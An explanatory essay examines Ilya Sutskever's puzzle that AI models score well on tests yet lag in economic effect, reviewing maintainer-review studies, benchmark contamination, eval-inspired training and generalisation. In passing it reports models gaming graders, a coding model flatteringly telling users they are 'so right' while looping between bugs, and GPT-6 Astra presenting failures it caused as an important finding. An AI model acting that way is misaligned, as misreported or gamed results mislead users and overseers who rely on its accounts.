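# Sutskever's puzzle: why AI models score well on tests but have had less economic effect

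## What Sutskever said in November 2025

In a podcast interview published on 25 November 2025, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever said that current AI models scored very well on tests he considered hard, but that their effect on the economy seemed far smaller than one would expect from those scores. He could not explain the difference.

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until 2024. He also helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current wave of AI research. In June 2024, he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Fortune*. The company's only stated purpose is to build a safe AI system far more capable than people. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, hosts a podcast of long conversations and had interviewed him once before, in 2023.

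### The terms

An eval, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to measure and compare models. A typical one might have five hundred programming problems, each with hidden checks that the model's program has to pass. The score is the share of problems the model solves.

The first stage of training a model is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large and broad collection. Given the words "the kettle began to", it should rate "boil" as likely, and when it predicts badly, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside it. In the interview, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said pre-training works so well because there is an enormous amount of such text and developers don't have to think hard about which text to use, since they use all of it.

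Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sutskever said that on a long task, a model may take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution, and it learns nothing until then because the single score at the end is the training signal for every step.

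An RL environment consists of a task for the model to practise, a setting in which to attempt it, and a rule for grading the attempt. For example, the model might get a copy of a software project with a known bug, a command line, and a set of tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. People have to choose and build these environments one kind at a time, unlike pre-training text.

Generalisation means doing well on tasks that differ from those in training. If a model trains only on contest problems and also gets better at repairing an old payroll program, it has generalised. A related idea, sample efficiency, is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Sutskever's example was a teenager who can drive after about ten hours of practice.

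### The exchange

At the start of the conversation, Patel said it was odd how normal it felt that investment in AI might amount to 1% of GDP. Sutskever replied that the investment felt abstract because people had so far felt AI only through news of companies announcing huge sums. Patel took him to mean that ordinary life would feel much the same even once AI became extremely powerful. Sutskever disagreed. He expected strong economic forces to spread AI through the economy, which economists call diffusion, and people to feel the result very strongly.

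Patel then asked when Sutskever expected AI to affect the economy, adding that the models "seem smarter than their economic impact would imply". Sutskever agreed and called this one of the very confusing things about the models. He asked how to reconcile their good results on hard evals with an economic impact that seemed "dramatically behind". He gave the example of a coding model that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first when it fixes the second.

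Sutskever offered two possible explanations. One, which he called whimsical, was that RL makes models too narrowly focused. The other was that developers, without quite intending to, take inspiration from the evals when they choose RL environments. He thought this, combined with poor generalisation, could explain much of the puzzle. He compared the models to a student who over-prepares for programming contests.

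Patel had asked about the economy, but Sutskever talked mostly about how models behave. There are two gaps, one between a model's eval scores and how well it does real work, and another between how well it does real work and how much the economy changes as a result. The coding example concerns only the first. A model with that fault could still earn its maker a great deal of money, and firms could take years to reorganise around a model without it. Both of Sutskever's explanations are also about training, so even if they are right, they explain little about how fast firms adopt a new tool.

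At the end of his answer, Sutskever acknowledged that the claim was loose, saying that people do not yet even understand what they mean by the disconnect between eval performance and real-world performance. An eval score is calculated by a set rule, but "real-world performance" could mean code that a project accepts, hours that a worker saves, revenue, or output per head, and these can move in different directions. Sutskever also did not name an eval, a model or an economic figure when he set out the puzzle. He was giving an impression, though he was unusually well placed to form one, and testing it would first require deciding what to measure.

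Some sources have since wrongly attributed Patel's line about smart models to Sutskever. StationLM's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), a machine-made summary of the episode, joins Patel's sentence to the start of Sutskever's reply and quotes both as Sutskever's words, probably because the automatic transcript on the same page has no speaker labels. (The page also names Jan Leike, instead of Gross, as the SSI co-founder who left for Meta.) A video commentator whose talk appears on Learning Library likewise thanked Sutskever for pointing out that the models are smarter on paper.

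The misattribution slightly changes the meaning. Sutskever granted that models do well on evals, which is a narrower claim than that they are smart, and later in the interview he said that they generalise dramatically worse than people do. The rest of the wording is reliable. Patel edits his transcripts to read more like essays, but StationLM's rough automatic transcript has the same key phrases, including "dramatically behind".

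### What he did not claim

Sutskever expected people to feel AI's impact strongly, and he told Patel that very rapid economic growth was possible once companies deployed AI widely. He would not say how rapid. He said an AI that learns quickly would be a very efficient worker, but the world is big and its parts move at different speeds. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster. This forecast was about future systems that pick up a job the way a new employee does. Asked when a system that learns as well as a person might arrive, he said 5 to 20 years.

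Sutskever was less hopeful about the existing approach, but he still thought it could bring in a lot of money. Patel asked whether stalling would mean that the other companies earned no more than the low hundreds of billions. Sutskever answered that even then they could make "stupendous revenue", though profits were less certain because the companies would have to work hard to set themselves apart from one another. Large sales of AI are therefore compatible with his diagnosis. They do count against the separate claim that the economic impact is dramatically behind, which can go out of date.

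Sutskever divided the recent past into an age of research, from roughly 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from roughly 2020 to 2025, when the field improved models by giving them more data, more computing power and larger networks. He said the field was now "back to the age of research", only with big computers. Text for pre-training is finite, and companies had moved on to scaling RL, which uses a lot of computing power for relatively little learning per attempt. He thought a further hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything. Many readers nevertheless thought he had declared the end of scaling.

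The day after the interview, Ojha, in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, took this to mean that pure scaling had reached diminishing returns. *Ilya Sutskever*, a page of study notes last checked in April 2026, goes further and quotes him as declaring "the age of scaling is over". The transcript does not contain that sentence. The closest remark is the one about the age of research, about 21 minutes in. The notes also put "there is only one internet" in quotation marks, which is also missing from the transcript, although Sutskever did make the underlying point that data is finite.

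Sutskever corrected this reading in a post on X on 28 November. He wrote that scaling current methods would keep producing improvements and that progress would not stall, but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025).

The Decoder described the post as walking back Sutskever's comments, which is about half right. The post still said that something was missing from current systems, but it dropped the suggestion that progress would stall. In the interview, he had said that the present approach would go some distance and then "peter out", and he did not object when Patel talked of stalling. But in his next sentence he had also said that current systems would keep improving without becoming what he was looking for.

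Going by the interview, that ingredient is reliable generalisation. Sutskever also discussed another candidate, the value function, which is a running judgement of how well an attempt is going. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. But he thought a model could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. He called poor generalisation the fundamental problem.

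After the correction, Sutskever's position is harder to test than it seemed from the headlines. He expects better eval scores, so they don't count against it. The evidence against it would have to be models that learn unfamiliar work about as easily and reliably as people do.

### An earlier answer, and a stake in the new one

Sutskever had answered a version of the same question in the 2023 interview with Patel, when he was still at OpenAI. Patel first asked what share of GDP AI would account for by 2030, and Sutskever said he could imagine a huge percentage or a disappointingly small one. Patel then asked what would have gone wrong if language models had created little economic value by 2030. "My answer would be reliability," Sutskever said. He explained that if people still had to double-check every answer, that would limit the systems' value.

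The remark shows that Sutskever had long been aware of this weakness, but it was not a prediction that came true in 2025, because the question was about 2030 and he said twice that he did not expect the outcome it described. Earlier in the same conversation he had compared the models to a self-driving Tesla, which looks as though it can do everything but is still a long way from being reliable. When Patel suggested that the models might turn out to be technologically mature but unreliable, Sutskever did not accept the distinction, saying that a technology that is not reliable is, in some sense, not mature.

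In 2023 Sutskever described users' need to check a model's work, and in 2025 he proposed poor generalisation as the cause. A model that generalises poorly will do well on tasks close to its training but make odd mistakes on slightly different ones. His view of the remedy also changed. In 2023 he spoke of doing some more work to iron out the issues, and he thought the existing approach would go really far, even if it was probably not the final form. By 2025 he believed that people's ability to learn points to some principle of machine learning that current training lacks. The 2023 remark may be more useful to anyone looking for evidence, since it is easier to observe how much checking a model's work needs than how well the model generalises.

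Sutskever also had a financial interest in the newer diagnosis. He had been chief executive of SSI since Gross left for Meta in mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*. The company had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview, and he said its different technical approach set it apart. Investors have much more reason to back such a company if current models lack something fundamental than if more of the same training is enough.

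Sutskever would not tell Patel what the approach was, saying that circumstances made it hard to discuss. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SSI had raised more than $7 billion and was valued at $32 billion, but had not yet released any notable models or research papers. His remedy therefore remains untested in public. His diagnosis does not depend on the remedy, because it concerns models that other companies sell and anyone can try. His stake in the answer also has no bearing on whether the diagnosis is right.

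## Do high test scores mean useful work?

### The two-bug loop

Sutskever's example of the two alternating bugs came from vibe coding, which means making software by telling a model what the program should do and accepting the code with little inspection. He told Patel that the model answers each bug report by telling the user they are "so right", then fixes one bug and introduces the other. This can continue indefinitely, with the model responding to every request without improving the program.

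Whether an eval would catch the loop depends on what the grader checks. Suppose an online shop's program miscalculates discounts. The model's repair breaks the sales tax, and its next repair fixes the tax but breaks the discounts again. If the grader checks only the bug the user just reported, the model passes every time, even though the shop still gets one of the two sums wrong. A grader that also reruns the tests from earlier rounds would fail the second repair, because the discount test would no longer pass. If the shop already had a sales tax test, the grader would fail the first repair too.

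SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software issues, checks whether a model's fix breaks something else. It gives the model an open-source project's code from before someone fixed a reported fault, then runs hidden tests on the model's version. Some of these tests failed before the fix and should now pass. Others already passed and should still pass, so a model that fixes a discount calculation but breaks the tax calculation gets no credit if a test covers the tax. Sutskever's anecdote therefore does not by itself show how a high score can mislead. A model could still score well and have the problem he describes, because SWE-bench grades one repair rather than a series, and its tests cover only what the project's developers thought to test.

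The loop may also be less typical than it was, though the evidence for this, like Sutskever's, is one user's impression. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) still found areas where the model fell well behind people, but he wrote that the unevenness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

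### Passing the tests and passing review

A more direct way to find out what a SWE-bench score is worth is to have the people who maintain the software review the code. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this kind in March 2026. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers either accept ("merge") or reject. The five models that wrote them came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, so they belong to the generation people were using when Sutskever spoke.

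The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. To see how consistent their decisions were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and they approved only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the adjusted approval rate was 24 percentage points below the automated test score.

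Maintainers rejected changes for different reasons. Some changes did not solve the problem. Some solved it but broke other code, as in the first half of Sutskever's loop, and the tests meant to catch this did not catch it. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to a maintainer but may not matter to a vibe coder who never reads the code. The newer models' faults were milder. The share of fully acceptable changes barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

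METR cautioned that the models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, and it thought better prompting might fix many of the problems. However, METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. Automated tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI has reported that some tests in SWE-bench do this, although METR's own small check found it on only 1 of 27 issues.

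A rejected change can still save time if a person can repair it quickly, but the merge study did not measure that. METR had tried to measure time savings in a 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could already complete 40–52% of SWE-bench issues on their own.

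That trial used tools from early 2025, so its result is now dated. METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, pointed towards a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. If the people who benefit most drop out of a trial, it will understate the benefit.

A newer design avoids this difficulty by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that users of Opus 4.6, a model from early in the year, reached in eight. People working with the newer model thus gained a lot from a few months of model progress. But the task had a single number to improve, which makes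 it much more like an eval than most work is, and the pilot had no group working without AI.

### How the gap has moved

The sharpest change since the interview is on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At its launch, a month before the interview, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

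Fable 5.2 would still disappoint the client on nearly three in five projects. A client who can't tell in advance which ones has to check them all. Sutskever was describing this problem in 2023 when he named reliability as the likely obstacle.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar shortfall when it tried models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models met 65% of the requirements, and that any of the work would have been rejected or sent back if a human employee had handed it in. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output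 too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of general capability. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, again, none met the standard. This result is slightly weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because Epoch had dropped a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right first time. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes each task once a model masters it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail, however much work models have taken over.

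OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports on work that the company's researchers delegate to AI agents. Of the tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, agents finished 46% without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

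These figures come from daily work instead of a test, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. They may avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make the results look too good, or delegate harder ones as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. The worst result here is on inference code, which fits poorly with the common explanation that models do well at coding and badly at matters of judgement. Epoch's results fit that explanation quite well.

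### Time horizons on tests and at work

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is meant to express test results in terms of human work. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take an engineer five hours, its horizon is five hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the start of 2026, had a horizon of roughly five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

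In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared such horizons with what OpenAI and Google had reported about their own staff's use of AI. He used a success rate of 80%, which gives shorter horizons than 50%, and estimated the newest models' benchmark horizons from their scores on Epoch's index. For matching models, the estimates were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

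Naam blames the gap on how evals are made. A machine usually has to judge success or failure, so eval makers pick clear-cut tasks and leave out the mess of real work. METR largely agrees. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's tasks as "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour and notes that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests on it.

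One of the three objections Naam's post answers is that Epoch's index may be the wrong basis for the estimates. The index does add uncertainty, and the underlying horizons are imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the variation between people, would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But even an error of that size would only reduce Naam's 33 to about 14.

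Another objection is that Anthropic, whose internal figures are missing from the comparison, may be far ahead. That could explain part of the 133, because the estimate there is for the best model from any company, but not the 33, which compares OpenAI's internal results with the estimate for a matching model.

The last objection, that some delegated tasks are impossible, weakens the headline ratio more. If nobody could complete 10% of the tasks as written, because a file is missing or the request makes no sense, a model must complete 89% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, it must complete all the others, and its 80% horizon falls to almost nothing however capable it is. OpenAI's data look somewhat like this. By Naam's figures, success is about 80% on 12-minute tasks and still 46% on tasks ten to twenty times as long. Success would probably fall more steeply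 if length were the main difficulty.

A large ratio between horizons also makes the gap in ability look bigger than it is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If OpenAI's tasks behave the same way, an internal horizon of 12 minutes could rise to 30 with only a slight improvement in the model. Naam has shown that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a job people can safely hand over, but his ratios don't measure how much less capable the models are at work.

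Whether the gap is widening matters more for forecasting. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggested that the messiness of real work may shorten models' time horizons by a fixed factor, which it called a "messiness tax". If so, horizons on real work would grow at the same rate as horizons on the evals, but with a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, so the delay would be roughly three years, or shorter if the recent pace is faster.

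There is strong evidence that AI models do worse on real work than on tests, but the evidence that the gap is growing is still weak. Naam thinks it is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. But that is only four months of data from one company, and the internal horizon would rise slowly anyway because it depends so heavily on the share of impossible tasks. METR's merge study also found that maintainers' approval rose more slowly than test scores, by about 10 percentage points a year. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not been the top scorer at its release, the difference fell to about 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

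### Why measurement is getting harder

Better evals would help to settle this, but METR has found them increasingly difficult to make. Opus 4.6 could do nearly every task in METR's set when METR measured it, so there were too few failures to estimate precisely how long a task it could complete. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks would narrow it, but Cotra pointed out that METR had few of them and had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing someone.

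*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. But they rated the newer models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

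Tasks like these are closer to a researcher's daily work, but no program can grade them, so people have to, and people disagree. In METR's study, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### The view that there is no puzzle

One response to Sutskever is that the gap is not surprising, because researchers built evals to compare models with one another, using tasks that were easy to grade, and nobody had shown that a high score meant useful work. Eight months before the interview, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) noted that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote assistant, and that it was unclear how rising capabilities corresponded to real-world impact.

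This view is right about the level of the scores. The way SWE-bench works doesn't justify reading a score of 60% as 60% of a programmer's issues solved, and METR's maintainers showed how inaccurate that reading would be. Someone who never read the scores that way would not have been surprised by the 2.5% result on the Remote Labor Index either.

Models got better at useful work as their test scores rose, which there would have been no reason to expect if scores had no bearing on usefulness. Within about a year, the best result on the freelance projects went from 2.5% to 41.3%, and within eight months OpenAI's agents doubled their success on tasks of two to four hours. Evals correctly indicated that the models were becoming more useful, but badly overstated how useful they had become.

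The view also doesn't address what Sutskever found strange, which is that models can solve hard problems and still make elementary mistakes. Employers can learn something from exams because people who can solve hard problems can usually avoid elementary mistakes too. A researcher good enough to design an experiment on language models would normally notice that a fifth of the runs had come back empty because of settings the researcher had chosen, but GPT-6 Astra did not. The scores misled people because nobody had validated the evals, but that doesn't explain why models can have one ability without the other. Sutskever's answer was that the companies train their models on tasks too much like the tests.

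## Does training aimed at the tests explain the gap?

In Sutskever's explanation, pre-training uses all the text available, but people have to choose the tasks for RL. There are many possible tasks, and developers want the model to look good at release, so they look for tasks that would help with the evals. Sutskever thought they did this inadvertently.

Training aimed at the tests would not produce a gap by itself. If models generalised well, practice on eval-like tasks would improve their other work too, so scores and usefulness would rise together. Sutskever therefore added that models generalise poorly. Poor generalisation would also not be enough alone, because a model that had practised on a random selection of real jobs would have no advantage on evals. If both claims are true, scores will rise faster than usefulness.

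Sutskever whimsically suggests that RL makes models too single-minded and unaware to do basic things. This could be true even if companies chose every training task without evals in mind.

### Practice, contamination and cheating

A company could raise its model's score on SWE-bench by training the model on thousands of bug-fixing tasks built from other software projects, which is the kind of training Sutskever described. The score could also rise because of contamination, meaning that the benchmark's answers are in the model's training data. Or the model could game the grader during the test, for example by finding a later version of the project that already contains the fix.

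A newly written test avoids contamination, and a sealed test environment prevents that kind of cheating. Neither corrects much for eval-inspired training, because a model that has practised on thousands of bug-fixing tasks will probably do well on new ones too.

The clearest evidence of contamination is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had checked for fairness. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns about each task to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the fix, including the line numbers, when it was given only a task's ID.

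Such memories help most when the test is unfair. OpenAI also reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. For example, some hidden tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning referred to release notes that described the detail missing from the task. Those 31 tasks are worth about 6 points out of 100, as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

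OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

But contamination probably explains only a small part of the gap. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. A model that copied the original fixes from memory should have had little trouble getting them approved, because the projects had already accepted those fixes. Models also do well in contests with problems written after their training data was collected.

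### Do companies build training tasks around evals?

Sutskever's remark about teams that produce environments was hearsay, which he introduced with "From what I hear". He said only that he thought these teams took inspiration from evals.

Better evidence comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for Epoch AI's newsletter. One startup founder said coding environments had begun as simple tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, with the same two kinds of test, and were now moving closer to how engineers really work. Prime Intellect, which pays outsiders to build environments, has offered bounties for ones based on prominent benchmarks. One interviewee thought the creators of widely used benchmarks were probably the best people to write training tasks.

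Developers can turn an eval into training material with little work. As Will Brown explained in a 2025 talk for AI Engineer, they can use the same software, tasks and scoring rule to evaluate a model or train it. In both cases they record the model's scores, and in training they also use those scores to adjust the model.

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI with Sutskever, wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) that teams at the labs "inevitably" build environments close to the benchmarks, and that he had lost trust in benchmarks as a result. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes one team's full method for contest training, which was to collect contest problems on a large scale, generate more training data from them and train models on the result. The larger of its two models beat the highest human score at the International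 Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The model's contest training used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, so a model can over-prepare for tests without any reinforcement learning.

Sutskever was therefore probably right that companies train on tasks resembling evals, at least in coding. There is much less evidence about what share of training these tasks make up, or why companies choose them. Companies could train models to fix bugs because the tests include it or because programmers pay for it. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reported that an OpenAI team used olympiad maths problems hoping to teach a model to handle ambiguity and nuance, a much broader aim than winning a medal.

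Barber and Denain also found significant growth in training tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. If tests come to resemble paid work, as the Remote Labor Index does, training for them will be hard to distinguish from training for the job. Training aimed at tests, which Sutskever criticised, could then narrow the gap between test scores and economic effect.

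### The two students

Sutskever illustrated his explanation by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, Patel chose the second, and Sutskever agreed. He said that models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers collect every contest problem ever written and then generate variations.

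Suppose, for example, that a contest score is ability plus the gain from practice, and that only ability matters at work. Suppose also that both students score 90, with practice adding 50 points for the 10,000-hour student and 10 for the 100-hour student. Their abilities are then 40 and 80, so the 100-hour student will do better at work. Without practice, the 10,000-hour student would have scored 40 and been just as good at the job, so the practice did no harm but made the score a worse guide to ability.

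Likewise, if targeted training raises a model's score from 40 to 90, a customer who expects 90 will be disappointed, but the model is no worse than it was. Without the training, the gap would be smaller only because the score would be lower. The drawback is that the company could have used its money and computing power for something else, just as the student could have with the 9,900 hours.

These numbers hold only if none of the practice carries over to work. If half of it did, the students' abilities at work would be 65 and 85. The 100-hour student would still be ahead, but the other would have gained 25 useful points from practising, compared with the 100-hour student's 5. How much carries over is the question of generalisation, so the analogy's premise is the claim that most needs evidence.

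It also doesn't explain where ability comes from. Patel asked what the 100-hour student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered only that such students have the "it" factor, and that he had known one as an undergraduate.

### Contest winners at work

Peter Norvig, a prominent AI researcher at Google, has withdrawn his claim that contest winners tended to perform worse on the job there. He had made the claim in a talk, where he suggested that winners were used to producing solutions fast, while slower and more reflective people did better. He later explained that the correlation had appeared in a small initial data set and went away with more data.

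A company's hiring process can create such a correlation even when contest skill doesn't make people worse at the job. In a toy example from *Berksons paradox* (2015), a university rates applicants from 0 to 100 on both contests and job performance, and admits those whose ratings add up to at least 150. Someone with 100 for contests needs only 50 for job performance, but someone with 60 for contests needs 90. Among the people admitted, the best competitors will tend to be worse at the job, even if the two ratings are unrelated among applicants. A simulation in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* started with a slight positive correlation between the two skills, but the correlation became negative among the people hired when the employer gave contests too much weight.

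Google may well have done so. Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for its Code Jam contest, recalls in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* that Google hired him as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, a good Code Jam result and no experience. He adds that Google's analysis grouped contest winners with people who had only taken part, so it could not have measured the effect of winning.

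Selection could also inflate models' scores. A developer that trains several versions and releases the one with the best scores will tend to pick a version whose scores overstate its ability, even if nobody designed the training around the tests.

### Building in skills one at a time

Patel thinks the money companies spend on training environments is a sign that models generalise poorly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he pointed to a supply chain of firms that build environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might need. Patel argued that teaching models these skills in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

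He also gave the counterargument that teaching a model a common skill once is cheaper than having every customer teach it. The prices in Barber and Denain's article support this. A training task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to make, and one estimate puts the computing power for training on it at about $2,400. A thousand spreadsheet tasks would cost between $2.6 million and $4.4 million, or a few dollars per user for a million users. A company could sensibly pay that even if its model could learn spreadsheets in an afternoon.

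Patel accepted this for common tools but not for skills specific to one workplace. He described a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. But laboratories prepare their slides differently, and training a model separately for every small task in every laboratory would cost more than it was worth. Patel's reply is convincing, but it shifts the argument away from spending. How well models perform on tasks that nobody has built an environment for is better evidence than how much companies pay for environments.

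Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a more hopeful account of the same spending in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said that RL was repeating the path from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text, mostly fan fiction as Amodei remembered it, and did not generalise well. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, although nobody had trained it to. Amodei said that RL began with maths contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. The aim is to train on enough different tasks that the model generalises to skills developers have not covered.

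If Amodei is right, a gap that comes from narrow RL should shrink as the environments become more varied. But variety is harder to get in RL than it was in pre-training, because people have to build RL environments, whereas developers could copy much of the web for pre-training.

Amodei conceded that sample efficiency was a "genuine puzzle", because models learn from trillions of words and people do not, though he guessed that it probably didn't matter. He suggested that pre-training partly does for models what evolution did for people, whose brains do not start out blank. In an earlier interview, Sutskever thought evolution could explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but probably not why they learn maths and coding so well, since those skills are too recent for evolution to have shaped.

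### Experiments on transfer

OpenAI had compared a contest specialist with more general models nine months before Sutskever told his analogy. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1, a general reasoning model; o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra RL on programming problems and a hand-designed method for choosing which answers to submit; and o3, a later general model. On the contest site Codeforces, o1 reached a rating of 1,673, o1-ioi 2,214 and o3 2,724. On the 2024 IOI problems, o1-ioi scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions and o3 scored 396, enough for a gold medal. o3 also beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified.

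The general model thus outperformed the specialist, and better contest results came with better software repair. But OpenAI did not isolate the effect of contest practice. o3 had much more training than o1, and some of it may have been on tasks like those in SWE-bench. The improvement in software repair was also measured by another eval, in which OpenAI later found contamination.

OpenAI's account of the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) has a similar limitation. Its models solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team, and GPT-5 alone solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI as saying that the company "did not train any model specifically for the ICPC", but this does not rule out extensive training on problems from other programming contests.

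Academic experiments use smaller models, but the researchers control what each model trains on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not improve its performance generally.

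In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues trained a small model in one simulated environment at a time and tested it in three others. In preliminary runs, its performance in unfamiliar environments fell as its score in the training environment rose. Here practice harmed performance on other tasks, unlike in the invented example of the two students.

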